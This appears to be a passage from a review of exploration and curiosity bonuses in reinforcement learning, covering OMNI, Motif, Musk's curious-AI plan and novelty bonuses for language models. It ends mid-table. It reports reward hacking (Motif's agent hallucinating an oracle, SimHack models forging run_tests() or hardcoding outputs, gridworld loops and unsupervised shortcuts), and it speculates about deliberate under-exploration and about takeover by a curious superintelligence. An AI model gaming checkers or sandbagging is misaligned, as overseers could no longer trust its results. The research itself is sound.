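OMNI chooses which task the agent practises next. It first compares the agent's recent success rate on each task with a slower-moving average of that rate. A task whose success rate has just risen from 20 to 30 per cent gets a high weight, while a task the agent always or never completes gets almost no weight. The language model then receives a list of the tasks the agent already does well and predicts which other tasks people would find interesting to learn next. If the model labels a task boring, OMNI multiplies its weight by 0.001.

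The main test used Crafter, a two-dimensional version of Minecraft. The researchers treated 15 of the game's own tasks as interesting. They added 90 boring variations, such as collecting several pieces of wood instead of one, and 1,023 tasks that the agent could never complete. If the agent were progressing equally fast on all 105 learnable tasks, choosing tasks by learning progress alone would give the interesting ones a seventh of its practice, while OMNI with correct labels would give them 99.4 per cent.

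The table shows medians over ten runs. A task counts as learned if the agent succeeds at least 20 per cent of the time.

| How the agent's tasks were chosen | Tasks learned (of 105) | Interesting tasks learned (of 15) | Success rate on interesting tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| At random | 4 | 3 | 10% |
| Learning progress | 55 | 9 | 52% |
| OMNI | 82 | 14 | 78% |

OMNI's agent also learned more of the boring tasks, although it hardly practised them. This is presumably because an agent that is good at collecting wood can also collect it five times. In BabyAI, a grid world with 1,364 tasks, the three methods learned 1, 4 and 8 tasks.

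OMNI did almost as well as a version with perfect labels, so the language model could tell interesting tasks from boring ones. But the researchers had decided which tasks counted as interesting, and in Crafter this mostly meant separating new skills from repeats. Further tests used combined tasks and the same task under another name, which are also kinds of repetition. None of these tests shows whether a language model would steer an agent away from a task that is both interesting and harmful.

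In a simulated kitchen, Zhang and colleagues let GPT-4 invent the tasks and write the code that checks whether the agent has completed them. It therefore also writes the task reward, which can differ from the task GPT-4 describes. For the task of slicing a potato with a knife, the code checks that the agent has seen the potato, then the knife, and then a sliced potato, but not that the agent used the knife. For the comparison methods, GPT-4 described randomly generated code. In one case the code required a knife in a pot, but GPT-4 described the task as putting a spatula in the pot and a knife in the microwave.

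*OMNI-EPIC* (2024) extended the approach to whole environments written in code. Herrmann and Schmidhuber (2026), in *Interestingness as an Inductive Heuristic for Future Compression Progress*, accept that OMNI works in practice but doubt that it will generalise. They argue that a machine may not learn most from the same things a person would, and that a language model has no special insight into what it is about to learn. They would rather have the system predict how much better it will get at compressing its data. *A Compositional Framework for Open-ended Intelligence* (2026) also defines interest relative to the agent, as whatever gives it new skills to combine.

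Such measures may suit the learner better, but they remove the only part of OMNI that comes from people. An agent that judges how interesting a task is by its own learning progress has no reason to prefer cooking to arranging forks unless cooking teaches it more.

### Turning preferences into a bonus

In *Motif*, Klissarov, D'Oro and colleagues (2023) used a language model to write the bonus itself. They worked with NetHack, a game where the player explores a dungeon that is different every time and has hundreds of kinds of monster. On 10 to 20 per cent of screens, the game displays a short message such as "The door opens."

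Their method has three stages:

1. Llama 2, a language model, reads pairs of messages from recorded games and picks the better one in each pair, or neither.
2. A smaller network learns to give each message a score that fits those choices. If two messages have scores r₁ and r₂, the predicted chance that the language model prefers the first is e^r₁ / (e^r₁ + e^r₂), so a gap of 2 corresponds to 88 per cent.
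3. A reinforcement learning agent plays the game and receives the score as a bonus, alone or added to the task reward.

Messages that score below a threshold get no bonus. For the others, the bonus is score/N^β, where N is the number of times the message has appeared in the current episode. With β = 1, the bonus for opening a fourth door would be a quarter of the bonus for the first. Motif therefore still rewards novelty, but only for messages that the language model rated highly enough.

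An agent trained only on this bonus achieved a higher game score than one trained directly on the score. The score-trained agent rushed down the dungeon, where stronger monsters live, while the Motif agent fought more, gained experience and survived longer. The Motif agent was also less likely to kill its pet. In two tasks that rewarded only reaching the third or fourth level, agents using random network distillation never succeeded, while Motif agents made significant progress. Here the bonus based on the language model's preferences matched how people want the game played better than the designers' task reward did.

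### Two good rewards, one bad result

The hardest task gave the agent a reward of 50 for finding the oracle, a character who lives below the fifth level. Trained on the sum of the bonus and the task reward, Motif succeeded in about 30 per cent of attempts. No earlier method had made real progress on the task without human demonstrations. But Klissarov and colleagues watched the agent play and found that it almost never left the first level.

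Instead, the agent survived for thousands of turns until it met a yellow mold, a monster whose body contains a hallucinogen. It killed and ate the mold. A hallucinating player sees monsters as other characters, and the agent stood near a monster without attacking it until the monster happened to look like the oracle. The success check used only what appeared on the screen, so it marked the task complete.

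An agent trained on the task reward alone did not find this trick, and one trained on the bonus alone played much as a person would. Klissarov and colleagues call the result "misalignment by composition", meaning that two rewards that each produce acceptable behaviour alone produce unacceptable behaviour when added. The flaw was already in the task reward, but agents trained on that reward alone were too weak to exploit it. The bonus gave the agent the survival skills it needed to do so.

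A policy-invariant bonus would not have solved this. *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* (2026) brings model judgements into the potential-based form, but in the oracle task a hallucinated oracle earns the same 50 as a real one. If hallucinating works 30 per cent of the time, it earns 15 on average, and the honest route is better only if it works more than 30 per cent of the time. Otherwise, a bonus that preserves the best policies would also preserve hallucinating.

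It helped to correct the check so that success counted only when the agent was not hallucinating. Motif still performed well, though it succeeded less often. Rewording the prompt with almost the same meaning also removed the trick, and the agent went down the dungeon to look for the real oracle. The failure was avoidable, but a designer could hardly have predicted from the two prompts which one would lead to it.

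Later methods have made this kind of bonus easier to use. *Online Intrinsic Rewards for Decision Making Agents from Large Language Model Feedback* (2024) matched Motif's performance without recorded games. *SENSEI* (2025) uses a model that understands images to judge which of two scenes is more interesting, then rewards the agent for reaching interesting scenes and for seeking uncertainty from there. In both test environments, the agent solved tasks during exploration and earned more reward than Plan2Explore, a leading method that seeks only uncertainty. *MaestroMotif* (Klissarov et al., 2025) gives each skill its own reward, based on a written description, and combines the skills with code. A designer could inspect these skills one at a time, but a more skilful agent is better able to exploit any flaw in the final task reward.

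### Creativity and control

Ecoffet, Clune and Lehman (2020), two of whom later helped invent OMNI, ask in *Open Questions in Creating Safe Open-ended AI* whether anyone can control a search whose purpose is to produce surprises. This kind of search, called open-ended search, keeps generating new things instead of working towards one fixed goal. Examples include simulated evolution and a program that invents new learning algorithms.

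They distinguish among the experimenter's ideal objective, the explicit incentives the algorithm applies, and the incentives of the resulting agents. In ordinary training, the explicit incentive translates the objective fairly directly, but in open-ended search it is a guess about what conditions will lead to something good, so the experimenter is more like an economic regulator than a product designer.

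Biological evolution shows how much these levels can differ. It explicitly rewarded only survival and reproduction, and it produced people, who feel hunger because hunger kept their ancestors alive. In rich countries, more people now die of obesity or drug addiction than of starvation. Yet Ecoffet and colleagues also argue that much of what people value, such as justice and creativity, came from going beyond what evolution rewarded. A designer who prevented every such departure might also prevent the best results.

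The evidence on whether people can steer such processes is mixed. Breeders turned wolves into dogs, and an experiment produced tame foxes within 30 generations. But an attempt to increase honey production led to "killer bees", and the cane toads released in Australia caused great ecological damage without solving the problem they were meant to solve.

Ecoffet and colleagues offer few firm recommendations, but they propose experiments that would measure how much control is possible. Researchers could stop a search partway, continue it from the same point with different random numbers, and see how far the results diverge. They could train a controller that receives an exact objective and learns which incentives lead the search towards it. Ecoffet and colleagues also propose tools that automatically explain how an unfamiliar kind of agent works, and models of human preferences that guide the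 search. A benchmark could measure how many new policies an algorithm discovers without ever testing one that crashes into a wall. Like the rover, the algorithm would have to recognise the danger before its first crash.

OMNI is close to the proposal about human preferences, but its experiments measured how many tasks the agent learned, not whether people could keep it away from bad ones. The argument about control applies most strongly to a search that designs new agents or new goals, and less to a novelty bonus on a fixed task, where the designer can at least test the finished policy against a known purpose.

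### The maximally curious AI

When Musk launched the AI company xAI in July 2023, he proposed making curiosity the basis of AI safety. *Contra The xAI Alignment Plan* (Scott Alexander, Astral Codex Ten, 2023) quotes him at length. Musk said he would pause superintelligence development if he could, but that this did not seem realistic. He planned instead to build an AI that is "maximally curious" and tries to understand the universe. He argued that it would favour humanity because "humanity is just much more interesting than not", in the same way that Earth is far more interesting than Mars.

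Musk thought making an AI curious was better than programming morality into it, because somebody would have to decide whose morality to use. He also feared that an AI with a precise idea of good could easily switch to the opposite. Curiosity seems to avoid both problems, and it gives a powerful AI its own reason to value people, even if it obeys no one.

Musk still defended a version of this in February 2026. In an interview quoted by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz in *On Dwarkesh Patel's 2026 Podcast With Elon Musk*, he said that the mission of his company xAI is to understand the universe, and that an AI curious about the universe would want to know where humanity will go. He did not expect people to control something vastly more intelligent than they are, but wanted them to be "along for the ride". He also said he would tell Grok, xAI's chatbot, to expand human consciousness, which adds a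 goal that curiosity was supposed to make unnecessary.

By August, Musk was giving a different reason for building such systems. He told employees of Cursor, a company SpaceX had bought, that AI will inevitably become impossible to control and that SpaceX must therefore build it first (Landymore, 2026, *Elon Musk Just Said Something About AI That's Literally Incomprehensible*). Landymore objects that being first makes no difference if nobody can control the result. But it could make a difference if the first builder gave the AI better goals, so Musk's case still depends on whether curiosity is a good goal.

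### Does interest lead to preservation?

An AI that maximises interest would compare humanity with the most interesting thing it could do with the same matter and energy, not only with Mars. Musk suggested in the interview that robots would be duller than people because they are all the same. Mowshowitz replies that an AI that cared about this could make the robots different from one another.

Alexander next objects that curiosity runs out. Scientists have built colonies of happy, well-adjusted rats to see what would happen, and once they knew, they went back to other experiments. Suppose that the nth year of watching humanity is worth 1/√n to the AI, and that another use of the planet would be worth a constant 0.05 a year. Watching humanity is then worth more than the alternative for the first 399 years, the same in the 400th, and less after that.

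A defender of Musk's view can answer that people keep inventing things, so watching them might resemble the endless building, where every new tile earns the full bonus, more than repeated visits to a single state. The curious agent in Pong also kept its game going. And because extinction is permanent, an AI that is unsure what it will want to study later has a reason to keep humans alive.

These are good reasons to preserve information about people, but an AI might do that without preserving the people. Alexander expects a curious superintelligence to scan everyone and run simulations, which would answer its questions with less trouble than a living society. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares make the point more generally in *More on Some of the Plans We Critiqued in the Book*, an online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They argue that happy, healthy and free people are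 not a particularly efficient way to produce truths, so a superintelligence that valued truth above everything else would be lethal.

Whether curiosity would lead an AI to protect people also depends on how curiosity is measured. If the AI is rewarded for information gain, any protection would fade as it learned all it could about people. If it is rewarded for prediction error, static could be as rewarding as people, or more so. Alexander describes an AI that replaces people with random noise because noise is more complex, which is the noisy-TV problem on a larger scale.

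An AI that wants to know everything, unlike one that wants to keep learning, could reach its goal by reducing how much there is to know. Alexander imagines an AI that wants to know the position of every atom in the solar system and empties the solar system to be certain. Mowshowitz notes that the question of where humanity will go is easiest to answer if the answer is "nowhere".

### Does preservation lead to welfare?

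Even if the AI kept people alive, it might not treat them well. Alexander writes that many scientists are curious about fruit flies, but the flies seldom benefit. An AI might find suffering more interesting than happiness, or let half of humanity flourish and make the other half suffer as a control group. Fortune (2023) compared Musk's idea to the short story "I Have No Mouth, and I Must Scream", in which a computer destroys humanity but keeps five people alive to torture them.

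No measure of novelty or information now in use includes a term for how anyone feels. Welfare affects a reward based on these measures only where it changes what the agent can learn. Harm can even increase the reward, as in Montezuma's Revenge, where the bonus spikes when the agent loses a life.

The best reply is that interference spoils the observation. A naturalist who wants to know how gorillas live does not put them in cages, and Musk expects an AI to want to see how humanity develops. Free people probably behave in more varied ways than prisoners. But an observer who never interferes would not relieve famine or disease, and the age of plenty Musk promised would require active help. Watching is also not always the best way to learn, because scientists often have to intervene to find out what causes something. A maximally curious AI would have no reason of its own to limit itself to experiments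 that people would consent to.

### Could anyone build it?

Alexander also doubts that xAI could give an AI this goal. Suppose the company rewards every action that looks curious, and the AI learns to uncover Mayan cities and send probes to Neptune. Many different goals would produce that behaviour. For example, the AI might be curious only about things that already exist, and later forbid people from having children because children would complicate its picture of the world.

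Yudkowsky and Soares cite Grok as evidence. In 2025, after xAI instructed it not to avoid well-substantiated politically incorrect claims, Grok called itself "MechaHitler" and made antisemitic accusations. This is good evidence that a reasonable-sounding instruction can produce behavior its designers did not want, as the two Motif prompts also suggest. It is weaker evidence about curiosity, because the instruction concerned what Grok should say rather than what it should try to find out.

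Alexander accepts that every AI company has this problem, but thinks Musk's plan makes it harder to solve. Companies can test whether an AI follows orders in ordinary office work, long before it is dangerous, whereas curiosity has fewer everyday uses in which to test it. Mistakes are also easier to correct in an AI that follows orders, because its owner can order it to be curious and then order it to stop if it starts dissecting people. As for whose morality to use, Alexander replies that Musk would still be choosing the AI's goal for everyone, only less directly. He sees little evidence that AI goals flip to their opposites, and argues that if they did, a curious AI could also flip and prefer moon rocks to people.

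An AI like the pessimistic agents described earlier, which defer to a mentor when unsure, would be easier to correct than one that pursues curiosity for its own sake. Musk does not expect anyone to control a superintelligence, so his plan could not rely on correcting one. If xAI's idea of what is interesting turned out to be slightly wrong, nobody would be able to change it.

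## Exploration when language models are trained

Companies use reinforcement learning to train language models, and the usual complaint is that the models explore too little. As a model learns to solve maths problems or write code, its answers tend to become more accurate but also more alike. Entropy and novelty bonuses can keep the answers varied. But random text is the easiest way to produce variety, so designers have to stop the model from earning the bonus by writing nonsense.

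### Sampling answers and scoring them

*Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) describes text generation as a decision process. The state is the prompt plus everything the model has written so far, and the action is the next token, a word or part of a word. The next state is always the current text plus that token, so all the randomness comes from the model's choices. The reward is usually zero until the answer is finished, when a checker scores it. The checker may be a network that predicts which answers people prefer, a fixed rule such as running tests on a program, or another language model acting as a judge.

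The model explores by sampling. It gives every possible next token a probability and draws one at random, so it can answer the same prompt in many ways. A widely used training method, group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), samples a group of answers to each prompt and calculates

advantage = (answer's score − group's average score) / group's standard deviation.

Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and answers with a negative advantage less likely. Suppose the model answers a problem eight times, and the checker gives 1 to the two correct answers and 0 to the rest. The average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so the advantage is 1.73 for each correct answer and −0.58 for each wrong one. If all eight answers are wrong, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from that problem.

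Larger groups of answers are more likely to contain a solution. If the model solves a problem once in 100 attempts, a group of 16 answers has a 15 per cent chance of containing a solution, and a group of 64 has a 47 per cent chance.

### Why the answers grow alike

Suppose the model solves a problem by algebra in 60 per cent of its answers and by geometry in 30 per cent, and gets it wrong in the other 10 per cent. Both methods score 1, so the average score is 0.9. In the simplest learning rule, the push that each method receives is

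how often the model uses it × (its score − the average score).

The push is 0.6 × 0.1 = 0.06 for algebra and 0.3 × 0.1 = 0.03 for geometry. The checker gives both methods the same score, but algebra's lead over geometry grows because the model already used algebra more. The lead keeps growing until the model stops getting the problem wrong.

Entropy, the measure of randomness in the model's choices, falls as this happens. Some drop is normal, since a model that has found a good method should use it. Researchers call the drop entropy collapse when it is so early and sharp that the model stops finding new methods.

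Researchers can see the narrowing by comparing a model's average accuracy with the share of problems it solves at least once in many attempts. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Count Counts*, trained a 7-billion-parameter maths model with GRPO for 120 steps and then continued to step 260. Its average accuracy rose from 40.5 to 41.0 per cent, but the share of problems it solved at least once fell from 65.8 to 61.6 per cent. They also trained a model to write database queries and tested it on an unfamiliar set. After training, its most likely answer was correct 74.7 per cent of the time, up from 69.0, but the share of queries it got right at least once in 16 attempts fell from 94.6 to 82.9 per cent.

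Maniparambil, Karuvally and colleagues (2026), in *When RL Suppresses Its Own Vocabulary*, studied which reasoning behaviours become rarer after reinforcement learning. They taught a 7-billion-parameter model to solve logic puzzles from worked examples, trained it further on puzzles with reinforcement learning, and then tested it on hard maths. After reinforcement learning, the number of tentative ideas the model proposed per maths answer fell from 2.0 to 0.6, and the number of times it abandoned a line of reasoning fell from 0.41 to 0.08. Its unbroken runs of calculating and checking became about twice as long. Their explanation is that a model that usually picks the right approach to a puzzle gains little from considering alternatives, so training makes it do so less. On a harder problem, the first approach is more likely to fail, and the model again needs to propose alternatives and abandon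 the ones that fail.

Even so, the share of hard maths problems that this model solved at least once in 32 attempts rose from 23 to 29 per cent during the same training. Reinforcement learning can therefore make a model's reasoning more uniform while also helping it solve new problems.

### Why entropy bonuses struggle with long answers

The usual remedy for too little exploration is an entropy bonus, which rewards the model for keeping its choices random. In a video game with a few buttons, this makes the agent press each of them now and then. A language model chooses among far more options. Qwen2.5-7B, for example, has a vocabulary of 152,064 tokens, and on average fewer than five of them have a probability above one in a million at each step.

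*Correlation-Aware Exploration for Long-Trace Reasoning* (Hu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) argues that the bonus puts most of its pressure on tokens the model has good reason to avoid. The expression for this pressure contains the factor |1 + ln p|, where p is a token's probability. The factor is 0.3 for a token with a probability of one half and 12.8 for a token with a probability of one in a million. Since probabilities add up to 1, at most 10,000 tokens can have a probability of 1 in 10,000 or more. In a vocabulary of 152,064 tokens, that leaves at least 142,064 with a factor of at least 8.2 each, and these factors add up to more than a million. The same pressure applies at every token of the answer.

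A bad token also does more harm in a long answer, because more text builds on it. Longer answers are more likely to contain one. If one token in 10,000 is badly out of place, the chance that an answer contains none is 98 per cent at 200 tokens and 45 per cent at 8,000.

The sum overstates the effect on the network itself. In a standard network, the push on an unlikely token is also multiplied by that token's tiny probability, and Hu and colleagues present their sum only as a diagnostic. Their experiment is better evidence. They trained a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model in three ways and tested it on the 30 problems of a 2024 maths competition, with eight attempts at each:

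| Entropy bonus | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 57.92% |
| On all tokens | 53.23% |
| On likely tokens only | 58.13% |

Leaving out the unlikely tokens removed the harm, as the analysis predicts, but the bonus then had almost no benefit. The harm was about one and a half problems out of 30, and Hu and colleagues did not repeat the training runs to measure how much scores vary by chance. They did not test answers longer than about 8,000 tokens, so their prediction that the problem gets worse with longer answers is untested.

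Their own method is designed to produce variety between whole answers. It adds a random number from 1 to 10 to half of the training prompts, and trains the model to answer confidently for any given number while keeping some variety in its answers to unnumbered prompts. The model scored 62.08 per cent on the same problems. Adding the numbers without the extra training objective made another model worse, so the numbers alone do not explain the gain.

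### Nonsense is novel too

A novelty bonus can be more selective than an entropy bonus because it depends on what the model wrote, but it requires a definition of what makes text new. Exact counts are of little use, as with camera images, because nearly every long answer is unique. Dai, Song and colleagues (2025), in *CDE*, tried counting similar answers together. They turned each answer into a list of numbers that summarises its content, sorted these lists into cells, and counted the answers in each cell. Most answers landed in the same few cells, so the counts could hardly distinguish one line of reasoning from another.

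Another option is to reward improbable text. The surprise of a token is −ln p, which is 0.69 for a token that the model gave a probability of one half. A model that picked tokens uniformly at random from a vocabulary of 152,064 would average 11.9. If this bonus were the only reward, gibberish would receive about 17 times as much per token as a fluent answer with two equally likely options at each step.

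Less obvious kinds of nonsense also earn bonuses. In Zhang and colleagues' maths experiments, passages of Python code looked novel, although the model couldn't run the code. Zhang and colleagues also mention pointless repetition and rare characters, which a model may produce only because they earn the bonus. This resembles the noisy-TV problem, except that the model generates the noise itself.

### Three ways to limit a novelty bonus

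Dai and colleagues use the model's average surprise at its own answer as a bonus, but limit it to a fraction of the task reward:

total reward = r + ω × the smaller of |r|/κ and α × surprise.

Here r is the checker's score, κ sets the cap, α scales the surprise, and ω is a weight that falls during training. Suppose a correct answer scores 1 and a wrong one −1, with κ = 4 and ω = 1. The total reward is then at most 1.25 for a correct answer and at most −0.75 for a wrong one, so a wrong answer cannot receive a higher reward than a correct one, however surprising it is.

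The surprise bonus also makes the penalty for a wrong answer larger when the model is confident, because a confident answer earns almost no bonus. An entropy bonus cannot do this, because it is the same whichever token the model picks. In ordinary training, the model's confidence gradually stopped tracking whether it was right. With the surprise bonus, the model remained more confident in its correct answers than in its wrong ones.

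In tests of a 4-billion-parameter model on four sets of maths problems, the bonus raised average accuracy from 48.2 to 50.6 per cent. The best schedule kept the bonus high at first and then removed it abruptly. A bonus that never faded left the average unchanged at 48.2 per cent.

Zhang and colleagues use counts instead. To estimate how often the model has produced similar text, they train a network to predict coin flips. Each time the network sees a passage, it receives a fresh set of random flips, each +1 or −1. It can't predict them, so the best it can do is output their average so far. After one visit, the square of that average is 1. After n visits, it is 1/n on average, so the network's output reveals the count. (Random network distillation also uses a prediction task with no meaning of its own, but with a fixed target.)

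Their method, MERCI, then filters the bonus in three steps:

1. It keeps only the most novel tokens in each answer, 30 per cent of them in the maths experiments.
2. It discards isolated tokens and keeps stretches of neighbouring ones.
3. It removes passages that have nothing to do with solving the problem, such as code in a maths answer.

A final cap prevents the bonus from changing an answer's advantage by more than half of its original size. In the example with eight answers, a correct answer's advantage could rise from 1.73 to at most 2.60, and a wrong answer's from −0.58 to at most −0.29.

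MERCI raised the average accuracy of GRPO from 40.5 to 42.2 per cent. Without the third filter, accuracy was 38.9 per cent, below GRPO alone, so the bonus did more harm than good even with the cap in place. The designer therefore has to know in advance what irrelevant text looks like. This depends on the task, since code may be irrelevant in a maths answer but is what a programming task asks for.

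Maniparambil and colleagues pay their bonus only for correct answers. They measure surprise with a frozen copy of the model from before reinforcement learning, and average it over the 100 most surprising tokens in each answer. Their answers run to about 25,000 tokens, most of them routine, so an average over all tokens would be almost the same for every answer. They then compare the correct answers to the same puzzle with each other:

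total reward = r + 0.1 × z,

where z says how many standard deviations an answer is above or below the average novelty, up to a limit of 2. The most unusual correct answers gain 0.2 and the most ordinary ones lose 0.2. Wrong answers gain nothing, so gibberish earns a bonus only if the checker accepts it. One drawback of the frozen copy is that the bonus does not fade with repetition. A method that was rare at the start still counts as novel after the model has used it thousands of times, unless the other correct answers are just as unusual.

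On hard maths problems, the share that the model solved at least once in 32 attempts rose from 29 per cent with plain reinforcement learning to 36 per cent with the bonus. Its accuracy on a single attempt hardly changed, from 2.8 to 3.2 per cent. With the bonus, the model abandoned lines of reasoning as often as it had before reinforcement learning, and it recovered about 60 per cent of its earlier rate of tentative ideas. The bonus raised accuracy on one of the four kinds of training puzzle from 53.5 to 66.7 per cent but lowered it on another from 79.5 to 46.0 per cent.

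The evidence that the recovered habits caused the gain in maths is thin. The model with the bonus solved 16 problems that no other model solved, succeeding in 24 of its 512 attempts at them. Maniparambil and colleagues found the reasoning patterns they were looking for in three of those 24 successes and in eight of the 488 failures. The patterns were much more common in the successes, but most successes lacked them.

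| Method | How it limits the bonus | Accuracy per attempt | Solved at least once |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dai and colleagues | Fraction of the task reward | 48.2% → 50.6% | 41.9% → 48.5% (one competition, 16 attempts) |
| Zhang and colleagues | Filters and a cap | 40.5% → 42.2% | 65.8% → 67.4% (8 to 256 attempts) |
| Maniparambil and colleagues | Correct answers only | 2.8% → 3.2% | 29% → 36% (32 attempts) |

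The rows come from different models and problems, so they can't be used to rank the methods. All three bonuses helped without overwhelming the task reward. But all three also depend on the checker's accuracy, because a wrong answer that the checker accepts counts as correct and earns the same bonus as a correct answer of equal novelty.

### Wider search can find flaws in the checker

If a way to fool the checker exists, a model that tries more things should find it sooner. Deng, Bie and Ponomareva (2026) measured this directly in *SimHack*. They trained models of 0.6 and 4 billion parameters on programming problems with deliberately flawed checkers, in 325 training runs. In most runs, the prompt mentioned but did not show a function called run_tests() that would evaluate the program. A model could write its own version of the function, and the checker would accept a program that passed it.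 The researchers used a separate set of proper tests to determine which programs really worked.

In the other runs, the checker also accepted programs that passed only the examples in the prompt. One program for a grid-colouring problem returned 3, 6 and 580986 for three grids and 0 for all others.

Deng and colleagues recorded the first training step at which at least half of the answers were hacks. This step could come earlier when they raised the number of answers per prompt from 16 to 32 or 64. Their explanation is that more answers make a rare hack more likely to turn up and be rewarded. For example, if one answer in 1,000 is a hack and each step uses 16 prompts, a step has a 23 per cent chance of including at least one hack with 16 answers per prompt, and a 64 per cent chance with 64.

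The experiment compares runs by training step, but a step with 64 answers per prompt contains four times as many answers as one with 16. Hacking that starts in half as many steps therefore still takes twice as many answers. The experiment also widened the search by sampling more answers, not by rewarding novelty. A novelty bonus could have a stronger effect because it also makes unusual answers more likely, but the experiment did not test this.

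Hacks also compete with honest solutions during training. A model that hacked more often before training did not always reach the halfway point sooner. Training on easy problems first made hacking take over sooner, perhaps because the later, harder problems had few correct answers to compete with the hacks. Deng and colleagues used a simulator to choose four better orderings of the problems, and hacking then took over about twice as late on average. Before it did, those models also wrote slightly more programs that solved the problems honestly. A designer can therefore delay hacking by reordering the problems, without sampling fewer answers.

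### Narrow search can settle on the wrong behaviour

The opposite worry is that a model finds a behaviour that earns a modest reward and never discovers the better one its designer had in mind. In *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, Çağatan and Zhao (2026) studied this using a text version of the AI Safety Gridworlds. The model sees a grid of symbols and chooses a direction, but gets no description of the goal. As in the original, it trains on an observed reward, while a hidden reward measures how well it does what the designer intended.

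In Boat Race, the agent earns reward for entering arrow tiles in the right direction. The designer wants it to complete laps, but it can also earn reward by stepping on and off a single arrow. In Absent Supervisor, a shortcut crosses a forbidden tile. The observed reward penalises taking the shortcut only when a supervisor is present, while the hidden reward always penalises it.

Çağatan and Zhao trained models of 1.5, 3, 7 and 14 billion parameters with GRPO. The table gives approximate scores for the two largest models before and after training.

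| Task and model | Observed reward | Hidden reward |
|---|---|---|
| Boat Race, 7 billion | −24 → 22 | −23 → 0 |
| Boat Race, 14 billion | −35 → 22 | −29 → 0 |
| Absent Supervisor, 7 billion | −50 → 25 | −56 → 10 |
| Absent Supervisor, 14 billion | −62.5 → 40 | −62.5 → 25 |

One of the three runs of the 7-billion-parameter model on Absent Supervisor stalled and is not in the "after" figures. The 14-billion-parameter runs on these two tasks stopped before training had fully settled. Models of all four sizes learned to step back and forth in Boat Race. Training also improved the hidden scores in the table, but it created a gap between the two rewards.

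An entropy bonus with a weight of 0.01 did not stop the models from settling on the same behaviour. With a weight of 0.1, they wrote incoherent text and their rewards fell far below zero. Prompts that encouraged exploration delayed the models' use of the shortcut in Absent Supervisor but did not prevent it, and a longer record of past moves made no difference.

Çağatan and Zhao conclude that the models settled on rewarding behaviour before they could discover the safe alternative. From their figures, though, a flawed reward seems to explain more of the result than narrow search does. In Boat Race, a much larger model, Qwen3-235B-Thinking, completed laps without any training on the task. Its hidden reward was 48, close to the maximum, but its observed reward was 24. The trained models already got an observed reward of 22 by stepping back and forth, so discovering laps would have given them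 almost no reason to switch. In Absent Supervisor, the 14-billion-parameter model's observed reward of 40 was about the highest that Çağatan and Zhao thought possible. The short cut earns more reward when the supervisor is absent, so an agent that explored everything would still take it.

A third task, Island Navigation, is a better example of harm from too little exploration, because its observed and hidden rewards are the same. The agent has to reach a goal without stepping into water, which ends the episode. Most of the trained models headed for the water. They seemed to mistake it for the goal, and ending the episode quickly also reduced the penalty of one point per step. Reaching the goal would have earned them far more, but only one of the runs with the 14-billion-parameter model learned to do so reliably.

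Four larger models nearly solved this task without training on it. GPT-4.1-mini, GPT-5-mini and two versions of Qwen3-235B scored between 43.7 and 46.0, where the maximum is about 45. Such models can use knowledge from their earlier training to avoid the dangerous experiments that a classical agent needs. This knowledge helped less reliably in a task with lava, where the same four models averaged between −55 and −7. In the failure that Çağatan and Zhao describe in detail, GPT-5-mini recognised the lava but misjudged its own position.

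None of these models is among the newest, and the trained ones belong to the Qwen2.5 family from 2024. Each update also compared only four attempts, while the programming experiments compared 16 to 64 answers. With larger groups, some of the models that headed for the water might not have done so.

The two worries are compatible. Wider search helps the designer when the intended behaviour earns more reward than the model's current behaviour, as in Island Navigation. It hurts when a flaw in the checker is easier to find than a genuine solution, as in the programming problems. In Boat Race the two behaviours earn nearly the same reward, so the designer has to fix the reward before more exploration can help much.

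### Exploring motives

Exploration during training may also vary the reasons behind a model's answers. A model could write a working program because it is trying to help the user, or because it is looking for whatever the checker will accept. The checker scores only the program, so a high score strengthens whichever motive produced the program.

Suppose the model tries to help in 90 per cent of its answers, and 60 per cent of those pass the checker. In the other 10 per cent it looks for whatever will pass, and 80 per cent of those pass. The average score is 0.62. Under the learning rule from the algebra example, the push towards looking for what passes is 0.1 × (0.80 − 0.62) = 0.018, and the push towards helping is 0.9 × (0.60 − 0.62) = −0.018. The rarer motive becomes more common because its average score is higher. If both motives succeeded equally often, the scores would not push the mix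 in either direction.

This argument is speculative. It assumes that a model has distinct motives that vary from one answer to the next. If they hardly vary, training can do little to favor one over another. Motives are also hard to observe. In another of Çağatan and Zhao's tasks, a tile could switch the agent off, and a safe agent would not avoid it. Qwen3-235B-Thinking got a nearly perfect hidden score, but its reasoning showed that it had mistaken the tile for an object to collect. An agent that accepted being switched off could have gotten the same score.

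If the argument is right, a bonus for unusual reasoning might bring out rare motives as well as rare methods, and the checker would then reward whichever of them score well. The tests of the three novelty bonuses measured accuracy and features of the reasoning, so they do not show whether this happens. A model that understood its training might also deliberately explore less than it could, to avoid learning something its designers wanted it to learn.

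## Agents that explore after deployment

The simplest way to keep exploration from conflicting with the designer's intent is to finish exploring before anyone depends on the agent. The designer trains the agent with a novelty bonus in a simulator, where accidents do no damage, and then freezes the policy so that experience no longer changes it. The agent then earns no more bonuses, and the designer can test the same policy that people will use.

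Freezing the policy suits an agent whose job closely resembles its training. It suits the tidying robot less well if it moves to a flat where a cupboard door hides the dishwasher. If the frozen policy doesn't include opening unfamiliar doors, the robot will leave the cups on the counter. Freezing also doesn't work for a system that has to keep learning from its users.

An agent may keep exploring after its policy is frozen, even though it has stopped learning. For example, training with a novelty bonus can produce a robot that opens every door whenever it is somewhere new, and the robot will still do this after the designer removes the bonus. A language model with frozen weights can also use what it finds, because the result of each action is added to the text it reads before choosing the next one.

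### How much an agent discovers

Many language-model agents explore too little in unfamiliar environments. In *Look Before You Leap*, Ye, Shi and colleagues (2026) call this premature exploitation, which means acting on knowledge from training before finding out how the new environment works.

To measure exploration, they list the places an agent could visit, the objects it could find and the actions that work there, such as opening a drawer. Each item is a checkpoint, and

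coverage = checkpoints found / all checkpoints.

An agent that finds 26 of 40 checkpoints has a coverage of 65 per cent. A program lists the checkpoints from the simulator's internal state and checks them against the text the agent receives, so no language model has to judge the result.

Ye and colleagues used three text-based environments: ALFWorld (household chores), ScienceWorld (simple experiments) and TextCraft (making items from hidden recipes). Each agent had up to 100 steps to explore without a task. A fixed model, Qwen3-4B, then attempted tasks using the agent's notes. The table gives averages over the three environments, and changes in the fixed model's success rate are in percentage points.

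| Explorer | Coverage | Change in success |
|---|---|---|
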